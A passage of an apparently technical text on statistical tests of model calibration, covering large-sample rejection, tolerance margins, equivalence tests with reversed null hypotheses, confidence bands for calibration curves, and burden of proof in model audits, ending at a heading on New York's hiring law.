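An evaluator can make any model testable by rounding its outputs, but the test then applies to the rounded model. Suppose a model outputs only 0.88 and 0.92, equally often, and is right 95% of the time when it outputs 0.88 and 85% of the time when it outputs 0.92. If both outputs are rounded to 0.9, the rounded model is calibrated, because it is right 90% of the time overall. Testing it is informative only for users who see the rounded outputs.

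## Large samples and null hypotheses with a margin

With enough data, a test of the exact null also rejects models whose errors are too small to matter. A fitted model is almost never perfectly calibrated, if only because its coefficients come from a finite sample. Suppose a model is fitted to 10,000 cases, the event happened in about 30% of them, and the model outputs the observed share as its probability for every new case. That share has a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. If an evaluator tests such models at the 5% level, 17% of them fail with 10,000 new cases each, and 85% fail with a million.

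Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, assume that every statistical model is false, so a large enough sample will make any model's failure obvious. They quote Joseph Berkson, who wrote in 1938 that a chi-square test would reject normality for any real data set of about 200,000 observations. Berkson argued that if the result of the large test is known in advance, "it is no test at all", and that running it on a smaller sample makes no sense either. Even very small imperfections in the data can lead to rejection. Lindsay and Liu tested whether the heights of 2,603 women followed a normal distribution, and the test did not reject normality when the heights were in tenths of a centimetre (p > 0.10). After they rounded the heights to whole centimetres, the p-value was 0.000.

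Valentin illustrates the problem with a forecaster who slightly understates the spread of the outcomes. The forecaster says that each error Y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the true standard deviation is 1 + ε. If the forecaster were right, Y² would have mean 1 and variance 2, and the sum of n squared errors would have mean n and variance 2n. The evaluator can therefore use the statistic

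Z = (ΣY² − n) / √(2n),

which is approximately standard normal under the null. In fact, the mean of Y² is (1 + ε)², or about 1 + 2ε, so Z averages about

2εn / √(2n) = ε√(2n).

This grows without limit as n increases, for any ε above zero. A two-sided 5% test has 80% power when the average of Z is about 2.8, which requires n ≈ 3.9/ε².

| Excess of true over stated spread | True coverage of the 95% intervals | Forecasts for 80% power |
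|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 400 |
| 3% | 94.3% | 4,400 |
| 1% | 94.8% | 39,000 |
| 0.1% | 94.98% | 3.9 million |

Few users would care if a forecaster's 95% intervals covered 94.98% of outcomes, but a test on ten million forecasts would probably reject the null hypothesis of perfect calibration.

Medical researchers met this problem when their databases grew. Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, simulated intensive care patients whose risk of dying in hospital depended on 23 variables. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of three sizes and applied the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. When the predictions were right, the sample size made no difference to the results. They then let the observed mortality differ from the predicted mortality by 0.4%. (This almost certainly means percentage points, because a relative error of 0.4% would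 be practically undetectable even with 50,000 patients.)

| Patients | Slightly wrong models rejected at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 34% |
| 50,000 | 100% |

The two smaller sample sizes are similar to those used for earlier critical care models, and 50,000 is similar to those used for more recent ones. A new model could therefore fail the test when an older model with the same error passed, only because researchers tested the new one on more patients.

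### Is the test too powerful?

Some statisticians blame the test for rejecting models in large samples. Lemeshow, one of its inventors, writes that in very large data sets it "may be too powerful" and may indicate that a model is poorly calibrated when it is not. Connelly and Lalonde, in *Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*, call it "over-powered" from about 100,000 observations. Lindsay and Liu lean towards a different view, that the test works correctly but nobody needs to know whether a model fits exactly. They point out that if a goodness-of-fit test is supposed to show whether a model is useful, then the model's usefulness would depend on the size of the sample used to check it, which makes no sense.

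Kramer and Zimmerman's results support the second view. The test did not reject correct models more often as the sample grew, and the models it rejected were wrong by 0.4 points. High power is a problem only if the evaluator wants small errors to go undetected. It is better to state which errors are acceptable than to rely on a sample too small to detect them.

In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) used US birth records to fit three models that predict low birth weight, then tested them on a million births left out of the fitting. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected all three with p-values of practically zero. The researchers then computed a confidence band that contains the whole calibration curve with 95% probability, provided the curve never decreases. For one model, the band put the true frequency between 4.6% and 6.7%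 when the output was 5%. They call this model remarkably well calibrated for small predictions, though others may disagree, since 6.7% is a third higher than 5%. Readers can use the band to judge whether the error is acceptable. They can't do so from the p-values, which are the same for this model as for the other two, which have visible faults.

### Repairs that weaken the test

If the test is too powerful, the obvious repair is to reduce its power. Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow proposed in 2013 to do this by using more groups as the sample grows. Lemeshow gives their rule for samples between 1,000 and 25,000:

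g = 2 + 8 × (n/1000)²,

with at least ten groups and no more than half the number of events or of non-events. This gives 10 groups for 1,000 cases, 34 for 2,000 and 130 for 4,000.

The square in the rule follows from the chi-square distribution. For a given miscalibration, the noncentrality λ grows in proportion to n, while the statistic varies by chance by about √(2(g − 2)). To keep the ratio of the two constant, g − 2 must grow in proportion to n². Under the rule, a test on 4,000 cases therefore has about as much power as a test with ten groups on 1,000 cases. At 25,000 cases the rule gives 5,002 groups, and beyond that there are soon too few events for the number of groups it requires. For larger samples, Lemeshow describes running the test with many different numbers of groups. For an intensive care model fitted to 37,913 patients, 28 groupings from 10 to 1,000 groups gave p-values between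 0.058 and 0.83.

Lemeshow and colleagues also tried subsampling. With at least 100,000 cases, they recommend drawing 100 subsets of 5,000, testing each, and concluding that the model fits poorly if more than ten tests are significant. The rule's implicit margin is the error that a test on 5,000 cases detects 10% of the time. Kramer and Zimmerman's slightly wrong models, which failed 10% of the time with 5,000 patients, would be close to this margin. An evaluator who uses the rule therefore accepts an error of roughly that size, possibly without knowing it.

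Lindsay and Liu turn the same idea into a measure, the credibility index, which is the sample size at which a 5% test would reject the model half the time. If a model outputs 0.9 and is right 85% of the time, the index is about 140, and if it is right 89% of the time, about 3,460. The index does not depend on how many cases the evaluator has, but the estimate of it does. As *On approximate validation of models* (2019) points out, subsampling cannot give an index larger than the data set, and the estimate is accurate only when the index is much smaller. That paper instead measures misfit by the share of the data one would have to treat as contamination for the model to be right about the rest. For the model that is right 85% of the time, this share is 5.6%, since 90% of the remaining 94.4% is 85%.

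### A margin in the null hypothesis

The statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed a more direct solution in 1954, which was to enlarge the null hypothesis so that it includes every distribution close enough to the model for practical purposes. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, apply this idea to the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. They divide the noncentrality by the sample size and take the square root:

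ε = √(λ/n).

For predictions on fresh data, ε² is the average of (c − p)²/(p(1 − p)) over the cases, where p is the output and c the true frequency, each taken as an average within the bin. So ε is the typical calibration error, measured in units of √(p(1 − p)), and it does not grow with n. The null hypothesis is

ε ≤ ε0,

which means that the fit is acceptable, and the evaluator rejects it only if the data show that the error is larger than ε0. The test uses the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic but compares it with a noncentral chi-square distribution whose noncentrality is ε0² × n.

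According to *Modified Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Large Samples*, the documentation of the software for this test, the default ε0 is the misfit expected from a model that gets a p-value of exactly 0.05 on a million observations. With ten groups and fresh data, that is

ε0 = √((18.31 − 10)/1,000,000) = 0.0029.

With a million cases, the rejection threshold rises from 18.3 to about 32. But the margin is tiny, equivalent to an error of 0.14 percentage points at an output of 0.5 and 0.09 points at 0.9. With 10,000 cases the noncentrality is only 0.08, so the modified test is nearly the same as the original. Kramer and Zimmerman's models, which were off by 0.4 points, would still fail almost every time with 50,000 patients. An evaluator who considers such models acceptable has to choose a larger ε0.

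A comment on the method seems to show the reverse problem. In *Discussion on “Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples”*, Liu and Fernández (2020) extended the test to outcomes with three to five ordered categories and simulated slightly wrong models with up to a million observations. The ordinary test rejected 52% to 72% of these models at the largest sample size, while the modified test rejected none at any size. Liu and Fernández suggest that the modified test is more conservative for ordered outcomes, but an error in the formula is a more likely explanation. Their comment gives the noncentrality as ε0 × n, whereas the software uses ε0² × n. With 25,000 observations and three categories, the correct value is about 0.3, so the modified test should reject nearly as often as the ordinary one, which rejected about 4% of the time. The printed formula gives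 about 80, which makes rejection practically impossible.

### A tolerance band with numbers

Valentin puts the margin directly on the frequencies. Suppose a model always outputs 0.9 and the evaluator accepts errors of up to two percentage points in either direction. The evaluator rejects the model if the number of correct answers is below the 2.5% quantile of a binomial distribution with success probability 0.88, or above the 97.5% quantile of one with success probability 0.92.

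With 10,000 answers, the first distribution has a mean of 8,800 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) = 32.5, so the lower limit is about 8,800 − 1.96 × 32.5 ≈ 8,736. The upper limit is about 9,253. A model that gets 8,900 right is well within these limits, but it would fail the test of the exact null, which it needs at least 8,941 right answers to pass. The next table compares the two tests.

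| Answers | Right 89% of the time: passes exact null | Right 89%: passes with margin | Right 85%: passes exact null | Right 85%: passes with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 99% | 67% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 71% | practically 100% | practically 0 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10% | practically 100% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With the margin, more data make the verdict more reliable for both models. The model off by one point passes at every sample size, and the model off by five points fails once the sample is large enough. A model at the edge of the margin, 0.88, fails at most about 2.5% of the time because it has almost no chance of exceeding the upper limit.

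For forecasts of a quantity, Valentin combines a margin with the one-sided test for intervals that are too narrow. The forecaster passes if, at every level λ, the share of outcomes inside the λ-intervals is at least

λ − √(ln(20)/(2N)) − ε_tol,

where N is the number of forecasts and ε_tol is the margin. With 365 forecasts and a margin of 0.02, the allowance for chance is 0.064, so at least 86.6% of outcomes must fall inside the 95% intervals. Valentin also describes a shorter rule, which accepts the model if the observed coverage is at least λ − ε_tol. This leaves out the allowance for chance, and a forecaster whose true coverage is exactly at the tolerance would fail about half the time at a single level. An evaluator should use the full formula.

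A fixed margin of two points is lenient at extreme levels, where it allows a 99% interval to miss three times as many outcomes as it should. LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, lets the margin shrink toward the extremes and accepts a true coverage within

λ ± 0.1 × √(λ(1 − λ)).

The margin allows the coverage to deviate by 5 percentage points at a level of 50%, 2.2 points at 95% and 1 point at 99%. LeDuc uses a Bayes factor to test whether the coverage lies within this margin. The Bayes factor compares the probability of the data if the coverage is outside the margin with their probability if it is inside. The calculation requires a prior distribution for the coverage, and with few data the result depends heavily on the prior.

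LeDuc tried the method on a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a moving object, in this case a mass on a spring. The filter assumed a linear spring, and LeDuc made the real one increasingly nonlinear. With the mildest nonlinearity, the test of exact calibration could detect the problem in large samples, but the test with a margin accepted the filter at every sample size, up to 2,000 observations. Both tests rejected the filter at stronger nonlinearities.

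### Where a margin comes from

Hodges and Lehmann did not say much about how to choose the margin, except that it raises problems similar to choosing the alternative for a power calculation. The best-founded choice starts from the cost of acting on a wrong probability. Take again the doctor who treats every patient whose output is at least t, with a net benefit of (c − t)/(1 − t) for a patient with true risk c. A calibration error changes the decision for the worse only if the output and the true risk lie on opposite sides of t. If the error is at most ε, the true risk is then within ε of t, and the loss is at most

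ε/(1 − t).

For t = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, this is 0.025, or the benefit of one needed treatment for every 40 patients affected. Only patients with outputs within two percentage points of the threshold can be affected. If they make up a tenth of all patients, the loss is at most one needed treatment per 400 patients, and a hospital can decide whether that is tolerable. If the margin limits only the ECE, the errors may be concentrated near the threshold, and the loss can be as high as one needed treatment per 40 of all patients.

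This calculation requires knowing how people will use the outputs, so a model with many unknown users has no single correct margin. For example, if the output is 5% and the true risk is 6.7%, a clinic that intervenes at 20% still makes the right decision, but one that intervenes at 6% fails to intervene when it should.

Most published margins are conventions. Valentin says typical values run from 0.01 to 0.05 and calls them a pragmatic engineering judgment. LeDuc's factor of 0.1 is about 35 times as large as Nattino and colleagues' default ε0 of 0.0029. The two are on the same scale, although LeDuc's limits the largest error instead of the typical one. Neither number is based on the consequences of a decision. Lindsay and Liu prefer to express misfit as a sample size because they find such distances hard to interpret.

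A third basis for the margin is the smallest miscalibration that the data can reveal. Nattino and colleagues' default also belongs here, since it is derived from what a test on a million cases could barely detect. Because that sample size is fixed, the margin is at least the same for every model. Setting the margin at whatever the available sample can detect would be a mistake, because the least-tested models would get the widest margins.

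Whatever its source, a margin gives the evaluator a new way to influence the verdict. Valentin's weather forecaster, tested on a year of temperatures, failed a check of its interval coverage with no margin and passed with a margin of 0.02, though a test that also covered bias rejected it either way. A model that outputs 0.9 and gets 8,700 of 10,000 answers right fails with a margin of 2 percentage points and passes with 2.5, so someone who picks the margin after seeing the data can obtain either result.

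This objection is serious, but it is not a reason to prefer the exact null, which sets the margin at zero and so is rarely what anybody wants to test. The evaluator can answer most of the objection by fixing the margin, with a reason, before seeing the data, and by also reporting the smallest margin at which the model would pass. That smallest margin, about 2.4 points in the example, is also a lower confidence limit for the model's error. Readers who prefer another margin can compare it with this figure to see whether the model would pass.

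### Passing with little data

A margin helps keep a test from rejecting good models when the sample is large, but it makes the test more likely to pass bad models when the sample is small, because every model that passes the exact test also passes the test with a margin. With 100 answers, the margin of two points raised the pass rate of the model that was off by five points from 67% to 89%. LeDuc's Bayes factor, used with a threshold for strong evidence of miscalibration, can also pass bad models when the sample is small. At a medium nonlinearity, the test of exact calibration flagged the filter in 98% of trials with 2,000 observations but in only 9% with 20.

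Valentin calls the one-sided band with a tolerance a "one-sided equivalence test" and suggests that engineers can cite it in a safety case. But the null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the error is unacceptable, and it must be rejected using the data. Valentin's null is that the error is acceptable, meaning that the true coverage is at most ε_tol below the stated level. An acceptable forecaster will therefore pass at least 95% of the time, but an unacceptable one may pass too. With ten forecasts and a margin of 0.02, the allowance for chance is 0.39, so a forecaster can pass even if four of the ten outcomes fall outside their 95% intervals.

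## Taking miscalibration as the null hypothesis

In Valentin's test, a forecaster counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise. An evaluator can instead presume that the model is unacceptable and pass it only if the data show that its error is smaller than the margin. The null hypothesis, called the reversed null, is then that the error is at least as large as the margin. A test of this null is called an equivalence test.

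Forest scientists made an early case for testing models this way. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, applied the idea to a forest growth model and a large database of field measurements. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005), in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, added a version based on regression. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the null hypothesis is that the model is right, a model passes more easily when there are fewer data.
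2. A validation procedure should do the opposite, so that more data make it easier for a model to show its worth.
3. The null hypothesis should therefore be that the model is unacceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the model.

The following table gives the chance of passing for a model that always outputs 0.9. The reversed null has a margin of five percentage points.

| True frequency | Exact null, 100 outcomes | Exact null, 500 | Reversed null, 100 | Reversed null, 500 |
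|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 96% | 96% | 13% | 95% |
| 0.88 | 91% | 74% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.85 | 67% | 9% | 3% | 4% |

Step 1 is true of miscalibrated models. A calibrated model passes the exact-null test about 96% of the time at either sample size.

Step 2 is right only for acceptable models, since more data should make a bad model fail. Froese and Robinson (2007) tested the tree growth model in one regional version of the Forest Vegetation Simulator on a large independent data set. Even with this much data, equivalence tests did not validate the model as a predictive tool. It overpredicted diameter growth by 14%.

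Step 3 does not follow from the other two. With a margin in the null, more data also helps good models and makes bad models fail more often. In a later chapter, *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics* (2019), Robinson warns that presuming the model is right can lead to spurious validation when there are too few data and inappropriate rejection when there are too many. A margin prevents the inappropriate rejection. Reversing the null prevents the spurious validation, but only someone who thinks that a barely tested model should fail has a reason to reverse it.

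Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, give such a reason for human experts. They consider it worse to accept a badly calibrated expert than to overlook a well-calibrated one. That judgement could go the other way where rejecting a well-calibrated model would do more harm than accepting a badly calibrated one.

### Two one-sided tests

Suppose a model always outputs 0.9 and the margin is 0.05. If c is the true frequency, the reversed null says that

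c ≤ 0.85 or c ≥ 0.95.

The evaluator tests the two halves separately, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and passes the model only if both tests reject. The evaluator does not need to halve the 5%, because the true frequency cannot be in both halves at once. If it is 0.85, the model passes only if the test of c ≤ 0.85 wrongly rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Equivalently, the model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for c lies between 0.85 and 0.95. A 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side, so its lower limit is above 0.85 exactly when the one-sided test rejects c ≤ 0.85. Requiring a 95% interval to lie in this range would reduce the size of the test to 2.5%.

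The model that got 84 of 100 answers right has a 90% interval from 0.77 to 0.90, which extends well below 0.85. The p-value for c ≤ 0.85 is 0.67, so the evaluator cannot reject the reversed null. The two-sided test of the exact null also failed to reject (p = 0.08). The evaluator would therefore pass the model if they presumed calibration and fail it if they presumed miscalibration, but in either case they would not know whether it is acceptable.

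Running both tests gives four possible pairs of verdicts, shown here for an output of 0.9 and a margin of 0.05.

| Right answers | 90% interval | Exact null | Reversed null | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 895 of 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.91 | not rejected | rejected | The error is below five points and may be zero |
| 8,900 of 10,000 | 0.885 to 0.895 | rejected | rejected | The error is real but below five points |
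| 80 of 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | rejected | not rejected | The model is overconfident, perhaps by more than five points |
| 84 of 100 | 0.77 to 0.90 | not rejected | not rejected | The data settle nothing |

The data in the third row do not quite show that the model is unacceptable, because the interval reaches 0.86, which is inside the margin. The whole interval would have to lie outside the margin, as it does if the model gets 70 of 100 right.

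### Experts with sixteen questions

Organisations that need estimates of unknown quantities often ask experts for intervals, such as a range that the expert is 90% confident contains the true value. They check the experts on calibration questions with known answers, often by comparing the share of intervals that contain the truth with the stated 90%. Dharmarathne and colleagues treat this comparison as a test that an expert passes only if the two numbers match exactly. The test gets worse with more questions, because a perfectly calibrated expert passes 39% of the time with 10 questions, but only 13% with 100 and 8% with 250. With 16 questions nobody can pass, because 90% of 16 is not a whole number.

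They replace it with an exact equivalence test by the statistician Stefan Wellek, using a margin of 0.05 and a size of 5%. The table gives the counts that, according to their paper, pass outright. The last column gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert gets such a count, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Questions | Intervals containing the truth, to pass | Power for a calibrated expert |
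|---|---|---|
| 10 to 80 | no count passes | 0 |
| 100 | 91 | 13% |
| 150 | 135 to 137 | 31% |
| 200 | 179 to 184 | 51% |
| 250 | 223 to 231 | 63% |

With 100 questions, an expert who gets exactly 90 right does not pass outright. The count has to be slightly higher because a true frequency of 0.85 is harder to rule out than one of 0.95, since outcomes vary more at 0.85. Running the two one-sided tests separately would be stricter. For 91 right answers, their p-values are 0.055 and 0.063, so no count out of 100 would pass. Wellek's test passes 91 because an expert at either edge of the margin rarely gets exactly that number. With 250 questions, the two methods pass the same counts.

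Wellek's test also passes some experts at random if their count is on the boundary, such as 90 or 92 out of 100, to raise the size to exactly 5%. This gives only a little power in small samples. With 10 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert passes 5.7% of the time and one whose true coverage is 85% passes 5%, so the result is almost pure chance. Dharmarathne and colleagues concede that many analysts may find this randomisation distasteful.

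For larger samples, the normal approximation shows how many questions are needed. The expert passes if the observed frequency lies between

0.85 + 1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15/n) and 0.95 − 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05/n).

For n = 315 these limits are 0.883 and 0.930. A calibrated expert's observed frequency has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3/√315 = 0.017, so it falls between the limits 80% of the time. Dharmarathne and colleagues describe 10 to 30 calibration questions as realistic and 50 as an "incredible elicitation burden". A language model can answer 315 questions in minutes, so the burden is much smaller if reliable answers are available to check against.

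The required number rises quickly if the margin is narrower or if the model is slightly off.

| Margin around 0.9 | Outcomes for 80% power, true frequency 0.90 | True frequency 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 315 | 450 |
| 2 points | 1,930 | 6,400 |
| 1 point | 7,700 | never reached |

In the last cell, the model is at the edge of the margin, so it passes at most 5% of the time regardless of sample size. An evaluator who expects good models to be off by about a point should therefore choose a margin well above one point or plan for a very large sample.

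Dharmarathne and colleagues also applied the test to real experts. One group of 58 had forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef, and another of 21 had advised Japan's programme for the geological disposal of waste. The table lists the six experts they examined. The third column gives the probability that each count passes under Wellek's random draw, and the last gives the p-value of a one-sided exact test for overconfidence. Both are calculated from the binomial distribution.

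| Stated confidence | Intervals containing the truth | Chance of passing | p-value for overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 of 13 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 9 of 12 | 8% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 10 of 13 | 13% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 14 of 16 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 12 of 16 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 5 of 13 | 0 | below 0.0001 |

All six experts failed the test, and the paper declares them not well-calibrated. For five of them this conclusion is unjustified, because failing to reject miscalibration does not establish it, just as failing to reject calibration does not establish calibration. The expert with 14 hits out of 16 came as close to 90% as 16 questions allow, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would have passed only 6% of the time. These five answered too few questions to show whether they are calibrated. Only the expert with 5 hits out of 13 is clearly overconfident, and showing this requires a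 test of the exact null. The paper itself attributes the near misses to low power, which supports calling them inconclusive rather than "not well-calibrated".

### From one output to the whole curve

A model with many different outputs needs a test that covers them all. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall checked the averages and also used regression to check whether individual predictions agree with observations. For probabilities, the natural counterpart is to require the 90% intervals for the calibration intercept and slope to lie within set margins.

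Suppose a model passes only if there is enough evidence that its calibration slope is between 0.8 and 1.2. In the covid-19 validation with 949 patients, the slope had a standard error of about 0.077, so a model with a true slope of 1 would pass about two-thirds of the time. With the standard error of 0.051 that Snell and colleagues obtained from 531 events, it would pass about 98% of the time. But passing this test supports only weak calibration.

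If the model has only a few distinct outputs, the evaluator can run an equivalence test at each one and pass the model only if every test rejects its null hypothesis. Each test can use the full 5% level, because a model with an unacceptable error at one output passes the test at that output at most 5% of the time. Requiring a good model to pass every test reduces power.

For models with many outputs, Dimitriadis and colleagues construct the confidence band that they applied to the birth weight models. They assume that the calibration curve never decreases, so a higher output never goes with a lower true frequency. When the cases are sorted by output, the true frequency at the lowest output in any unbroken run therefore cannot exceed the average true frequency in that run. If the event happened in 30 of a run's 1,000 cases, the true frequency at its lowest output is unlikely to be far above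 3%, and the binomial distribution gives an exact upper limit. Each run also gives a lower limit for the true frequency at its highest output. The band uses the tightest limits from all the runs.

With N distinct outputs there are N(N + 1)/2 runs and two limits for each. To keep the total error rate at 5%, each limit can be wrong with a probability of at most

0.05/(N² + N).

For ten outputs this is 0.00045, so a limit based on a single output lies 3.3 standard errors from the observed frequency instead of 1.645. Adding up the error rates is very cautious. In simulations with curves that never decreased, the bands covered the true frequencies more than 99.8% of the time, although the target was 95%. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the bands need at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow.

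The evaluator can test both null hypotheses with the same band. They reject the exact null if the diagonal leaves the band anywhere, and the reversed null if the whole band lies within the margin around the diagonal. For the best of the three birth weight models, the band contained the diagonal everywhere, although the Hosmer-Lemeshow test had decisively rejected that model. Both results are possible because the band has less power than the test to detect small errors. At an output of 5%, the band ran from 4.6% to 6.7%, so the model would satisfy a margin of two percentage points there but not a margin of one.

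The assumption that the curve never decreases matters much more for the reversed null than for the exact null. A perfectly calibrated model always satisfies it, so it cannot cause false rejections of the exact null. But the reversed null includes models whose curves go up and down, and the 5% limit on wrongly passing a model is not guaranteed for those.

Without some such assumption, no valid test could reliably pass even a perfectly calibrated model. With 10,000 outcomes, the data from the earlier models with ten billion stripes and an ECE of 0.1 are almost indistinguishable from a calibrated model's. A valid test with a margin of 0.1 or less can pass those models at most 5% of the time on average, so it can pass a perfectly calibrated model at most 5.5% of the time.

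Dimitriadis and colleagues offer a partial check of the assumption that the curve never falls. If the lower limit of the band rises above the upper limit, the data contradict the assumption, as happened with one of the other birth weight models for outputs between 0.1% and 2.7%. In simulations, the check detected one moderate dip in the curve 16% of the time with 16,384 cases and 89% of the time with 32,768. It cannot detect very narrow stripes, because they average out within every run. If an evaluator assumes only that the curve never falls by more than γ, the guarantee still holds once the band is widened by γ on both sides.

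Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025), in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, extend the bands from yes/no outcomes to counts and amounts, such as the number of claims a driver makes in a year. They fitted a model of claim frequency to 678,007 French motor insurance policies, and the band showed that some of its estimates were wrong. After they recalibrated the model with a non-decreasing curve, all its estimates fell inside the band. But they fitted that curve to the same policies they used for the band, so this result is only weak evidence of how the model would do on new policies.

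Simulations by Delong and colleagues also show how much power the bands can lose. With 1,000 outcomes whose true means ranged from 10 to 15, the test of the exact null detected a shift of 0.5 in all outcomes 29% of the time. The means took only six different values, and grouping the outcomes by these values raised the detection rate to 99.5%, because the grouped band has to allow for far fewer runs.

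Their version of the reversed null, that the error exceeds the margin for practically every case, is too easy to reject. They reject it if the band fits within the margin on any part of the population, however small, so a model could pass because it is accurate for 1% of cases. An auditor needs the null hypothesis that the error reaches the margin somewhere, and should pass the model only if the band fits within the margin everywhere the model will be used.

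### Low power and other objections

The main objection to equivalence tests is that good models often fail them. *Seeking evidence of absence* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) raises this objection for tests of modelling assumptions. Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing affected and unaffected groups, assuming that the two would have followed parallel trends without the policy. The usual check takes parallel trends as the null hypothesis and treats a non-significant result as reassurance. Bilinski and Hatfield show that reversing the null corrects the error rates but can leave little power. In one of their examples, when there is no violation, a test has 75% power to rule out a violation of a given size but only 31% power to rule out a violation half that size.

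The reversed test does not need more data than the ordinary one to distinguish the same two possibilities. For a normal statistic with constant variance, a one-sided test has the same power to detect an error of size δ as the reversed test has to rule out δ when the true error is zero. This is nearly true for probabilities too. At an output of 0.9, a one-sided test needs about 250 outcomes to detect that a model is right only 85% of the time, and the reversed test needs about 280 to show that a calibrated model is right more than 85% of the time. With too little data, however, the ordinary test often misses miscalibration, whereas the reversed test often fails to show that a calibrated model is calibrated. If an ordinary test has 75% power against a violation, an evaluator who takes a pass as proof of calibration will miss that violation 25% of the time, which is five times the error rate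 that the reversed test allows.

The 2018 version recommended sensitivity analyses over tests, but the latest version, from 2026, is more favourable to tests. In one of its simulations, parallel trends passed the reversed test 88% of the time when the margin equalled the effect that the study had 80% power to detect, and 12% of the time when the margin was a fifth as large. Equivalence tests are therefore practical only if the margin is not much smaller than the errors the sample can detect, because otherwise even a calibrated model will usually fail.

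*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of this literature, considers reversed tests an improvement because they are designed to have power against large violations. It adds that passing one does not guarantee valid confidence intervals for the policy's effect. Passing an equivalence test of calibration likewise does not show that the forecasts are informative.

Another objection is that the margin is arbitrary. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019), a paper on equivalence tests for regression, lists theory, cost-benefit analysis and discussion among experts as ways to choose it. The doctor's treatment threshold was an example of cost-benefit analysis. Here too, the evaluator should report the smallest margin at which the model would pass, which follows from the 90% interval. For the model that got 84 of 100 right, this margin is 13.3 percentage points. Even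 for a model that got 90 right, it is 6.4 points, so this method cannot show with 100 answers that any model is within five points of 0.9. Bilinski and Hatfield likewise recommend reporting which violations the data rule out, so that readers can apply their own margins.

No equivalence test can show that a model is perfectly calibrated. With a margin of zero, the reversed null would include frequencies arbitrarily close to 0.9, and models with those frequencies would produce practically the same data as a calibrated one. A test could then pass the calibrated model no more often than it wrongly passes the others. Dharmarathne and colleagues found this in the rule that demands an exact match. With ten questions, its power and size are both 39%. A test of the exact null cannot prove perfect calibration either.

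## The burden of proof in an audit

The model that got 84 of 100 answers right passes or fails depending on what the evaluator presumes. Both sides of an audit have a stake in that choice, because the provider wants the model to pass and the auditor may act for people whom a bad model would harm. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat the null hypothesis as a legal presumption. The party that needs the null rejected bears the burden of proof and must supply the evidence.

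Cen and Alur write any requirement on a model f as a number g(f), and the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For example, a fairness rule might let a hiring tool select men and women at rates up to η apart, and g(f) is then the gap between the two rates minus η. Calibration within a margin ε has the same form:

g(f) = (largest value of |c(z) − z| over the outputs z) − ε.

With a margin of five points, g(f) is |c − 0.9| − 0.05 for a model that always outputs 0.9. Under a presumption of compliance, the null hypothesis is g(f) ≤ 0. This is the null with a margin, and the auditor has to show that the error is too large. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the null hypothesis is g(f) > 0, and the provider has to show that the error is small enough. This is the reversed null, except that Cen and Alur count a model exactly on the margin as compliant.

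If a rule presumes non-compliance, its requirement must be one that data can show a model meets. When a model has continuous outputs and a calibration curve of unknown shape, data can show that its cutoff calibration error is within a limit, but not that its largest error is.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Testing calibration also requires real outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. An auditor can submit invented applicants to a credit model, but those applicants have no repayment records. The provider and its customers usually hold the records of real outcomes, so the audit depends on what they disclose.

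### Who gains by disclosing data

Cen and Alur argue that if the auditor presumes compliance, the provider has no incentive to disclose anything, because the auditor can fail the model only with enough evidence. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the provider gains by disclosing enough to overturn that presumption.

The binomial distribution shows how strong these incentives are. Suppose a model always outputs 0.9, and the rule requires it to be right at least 85% of the time. The table gives the model's chance of passing an exact test with a size of at most 5%.

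| Outcomes disclosed | Presumed compliant, right 90% of the time | Presumed compliant, right 80% | Presumed non-compliant, right 90% | Presumed non-compliant, right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | practically 100% | 91% | 12% | 1% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 65% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 500 | practically 100% | 10% | 95% | practically 0 |

When an audit presumes compliance, only the provider of a miscalibrated model gains by withholding data, because the provider of a calibrated model loses almost nothing by disclosing everything. An auditor who knows that a provider has released only 20 of its 5,000 outcomes can therefore suspect that the model is miscalibrated, but the test does not take that suspicion into account.

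Instead of reversing the null, a regulator could keep the presumption of compliance but fail any model with fewer than 500 disclosed outcomes. This would cut the bad model's chance of passing to 10%.

The reversed null also gives providers a reason to disclose selectively. Suppose a model is right just under 85% of the time, and the provider has 100 outcomes from each of ten customers. Any one batch has a 2.8% chance of passing the test, but the best of the ten has a 24% chance. The 5% limit holds only if the provider cannot pick the batch after seeing the outcomes, so the auditor should draw the sample.

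### New York's hiring law

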